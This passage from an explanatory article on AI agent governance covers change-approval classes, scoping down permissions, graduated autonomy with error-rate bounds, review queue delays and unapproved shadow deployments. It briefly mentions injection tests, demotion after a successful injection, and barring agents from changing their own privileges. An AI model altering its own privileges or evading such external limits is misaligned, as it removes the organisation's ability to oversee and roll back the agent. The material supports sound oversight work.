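| 3 | The owner gives 10 working days' notice, and the security team can object | A change plan |
| 4 | Approval first | A change plan with new attacks each time |

Whether a change needs approval depends on the class the deployment would be in after the change. The help assistant is in class 3, but letting it submit and cancel leave requests would put it in class 4, so its owner has to wait for approval. Changes that only remove a capability need just a note afterwards.

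Notification after a change suits deployments where a mistake would do little harm before somebody read the notice. A change plan suits frequent, similar changes, because writing the plan takes effort and each later use saves some. Model updates are the best example. A change plan works badly for new tools, since nobody can set a pass mark for a tool that doesn't exist yet. Approval suits the remaining changes, which are rare and could do the most damage.

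Without this division, the organisation with 200 deployments would have to approve all 2,400 of its yearly changes. If 30 of the deployments are in class 4 and one in ten of their changes adds a capability, only about 36 changes a year have to wait for approval, plus any that would move another deployment into class 4. The rates are invented, but even if five times as many changes had to wait, the security team would have about 180 decisions to make instead of 2,400.

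### Fewer permissions instead of more assessment

Sometimes the response to a risky change that takes the least work is to reduce its scope. OWASP offers the same option when an agent exceeds what an organisation can control. The help assistant's connection to the leave records needed an estimated 120 hours of assessment because managers could open their teams' sick leave records. If software outside the model limited every employee, including managers, to their own records, the assistant would stay in class 2 and testing might take six hours. Managers would have to look up their teams' leave in the old system, which they can already do.

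Graduated autonomy applies this idea over time. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends starting agents with little access and independence, then using continuous evaluation to decide when to increase or reduce both. AWS's report *Reimagine 2026*, which Markovic summarises, compares this to a new employee's probation. The mail assistant could begin by drafting replies, then send them only to current employees, and much later write to outsiders.

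A good record during probation proves less than people may think. If an agent handles n cases without a serious error, then with 95% confidence its true error rate is below roughly

3 ÷ n

After 300 faultless replies, the error rate could still be as high as 1%. At 50 replies a day, that would be a serious mistake every two days. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 faultless replies, or 60 working days. The formula also assumes that someone would have noticed every error. If reviewers approve drafts without checking them, the record will look clean even when the agent makes mistakes.

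The record also covers only ordinary work. Handling 3,000 legitimate emails doesn't show how a mail assistant would handle a malicious one. Promotion to a new level should therefore require passing the adversarial tests for that level as well as a good record. This means that graduated autonomy postpones much of the assessment work rather than eliminating it. The owner can first find out whether the agent is useful, and agents that are never promoted won't need the later tests.

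The organisation should write down in advance which events would make an agent lose its independence, such as one successful injection or two replies that disclose someone's private information. Agreeing on this after an incident is hard because the agent's users want it back. The agencies would also forbid agents from changing their own privileges, and AWS's report recommends setting security limits outside the agent.

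### When slow reviews drive people to stop asking

Any review takes time, and people who can't wait may skip it. *Reimagine 2026* is based on interviews with 154 executives at 128 organisations, and Markovic reports that a number of these organisations still used review processes designed for six-month IT programmes. If a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval, some teams stop asking. AWS's report describes such a policy as "pushing it underground". An unapproved deployment is worse than a lightly reviewed one, because nobody is watching its tools or permissions and nobody can roll it back.

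Faster approval would help AWS sell its services, and the executives gave their impressions without counting cases. Slow review also can't fully explain why people use unapproved tools. If only about a quarter of European businesses have a documented approach to responsible AI use, many of the others probably have no strict review for employees to avoid. People also use unapproved tools because the tools are convenient, or because they don't know that an approval process exists.

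Still, the argument is a good one against reviewing everything slowly, and there are several answers to it. The first is to keep most changes out of the queue. Queues get much worse as reviewers get busier. In a simple model with one reviewer, where requests arrive at random and vary in length, the average wait is

s × u ÷ (1 − u)

where s is the average time a review takes and u is the share of the reviewer's time that reviews fill. If a review takes two days and the reviewer is busy 95% of the time, the average wait is 38 days. Removing a tenth of the requests reduces u to 85.5% and the wait to about 12 days. The remaining reviews are just as thorough as before, so a long wait may say more about the number of requests than about the care reviewers take.

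Bradesco, a Brazilian bank, uses a classification tree to sort its AI projects before they start. The branches depend on whether a project uses personal data, whether it runs live or in batches, and whether a person must stay involved. Each combination leads to a risk level and a set of controls, so a team can find out early what it will have to do.

Organisations can also give people something to use while they wait, such as a sandbox with invented data or the smaller version of the change. It also helps to give reviewers a deadline, so that the owner of a class 3 change can go ahead if the security team doesn't object within ten working days. This is risky for class 4, where silence should never count as approval.

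The remaining option is to make unapproved use harder. If employees can't authorise new connectors with their work accounts, a team that skips the review can't connect the mailbox. This stops the most dangerous connections but not an employee who pastes customer records into a personal chatbot account. Strict blocking would probably push more people to do that if reviews are slow, so an organisation should speed up its reviews before it blocks connectors.
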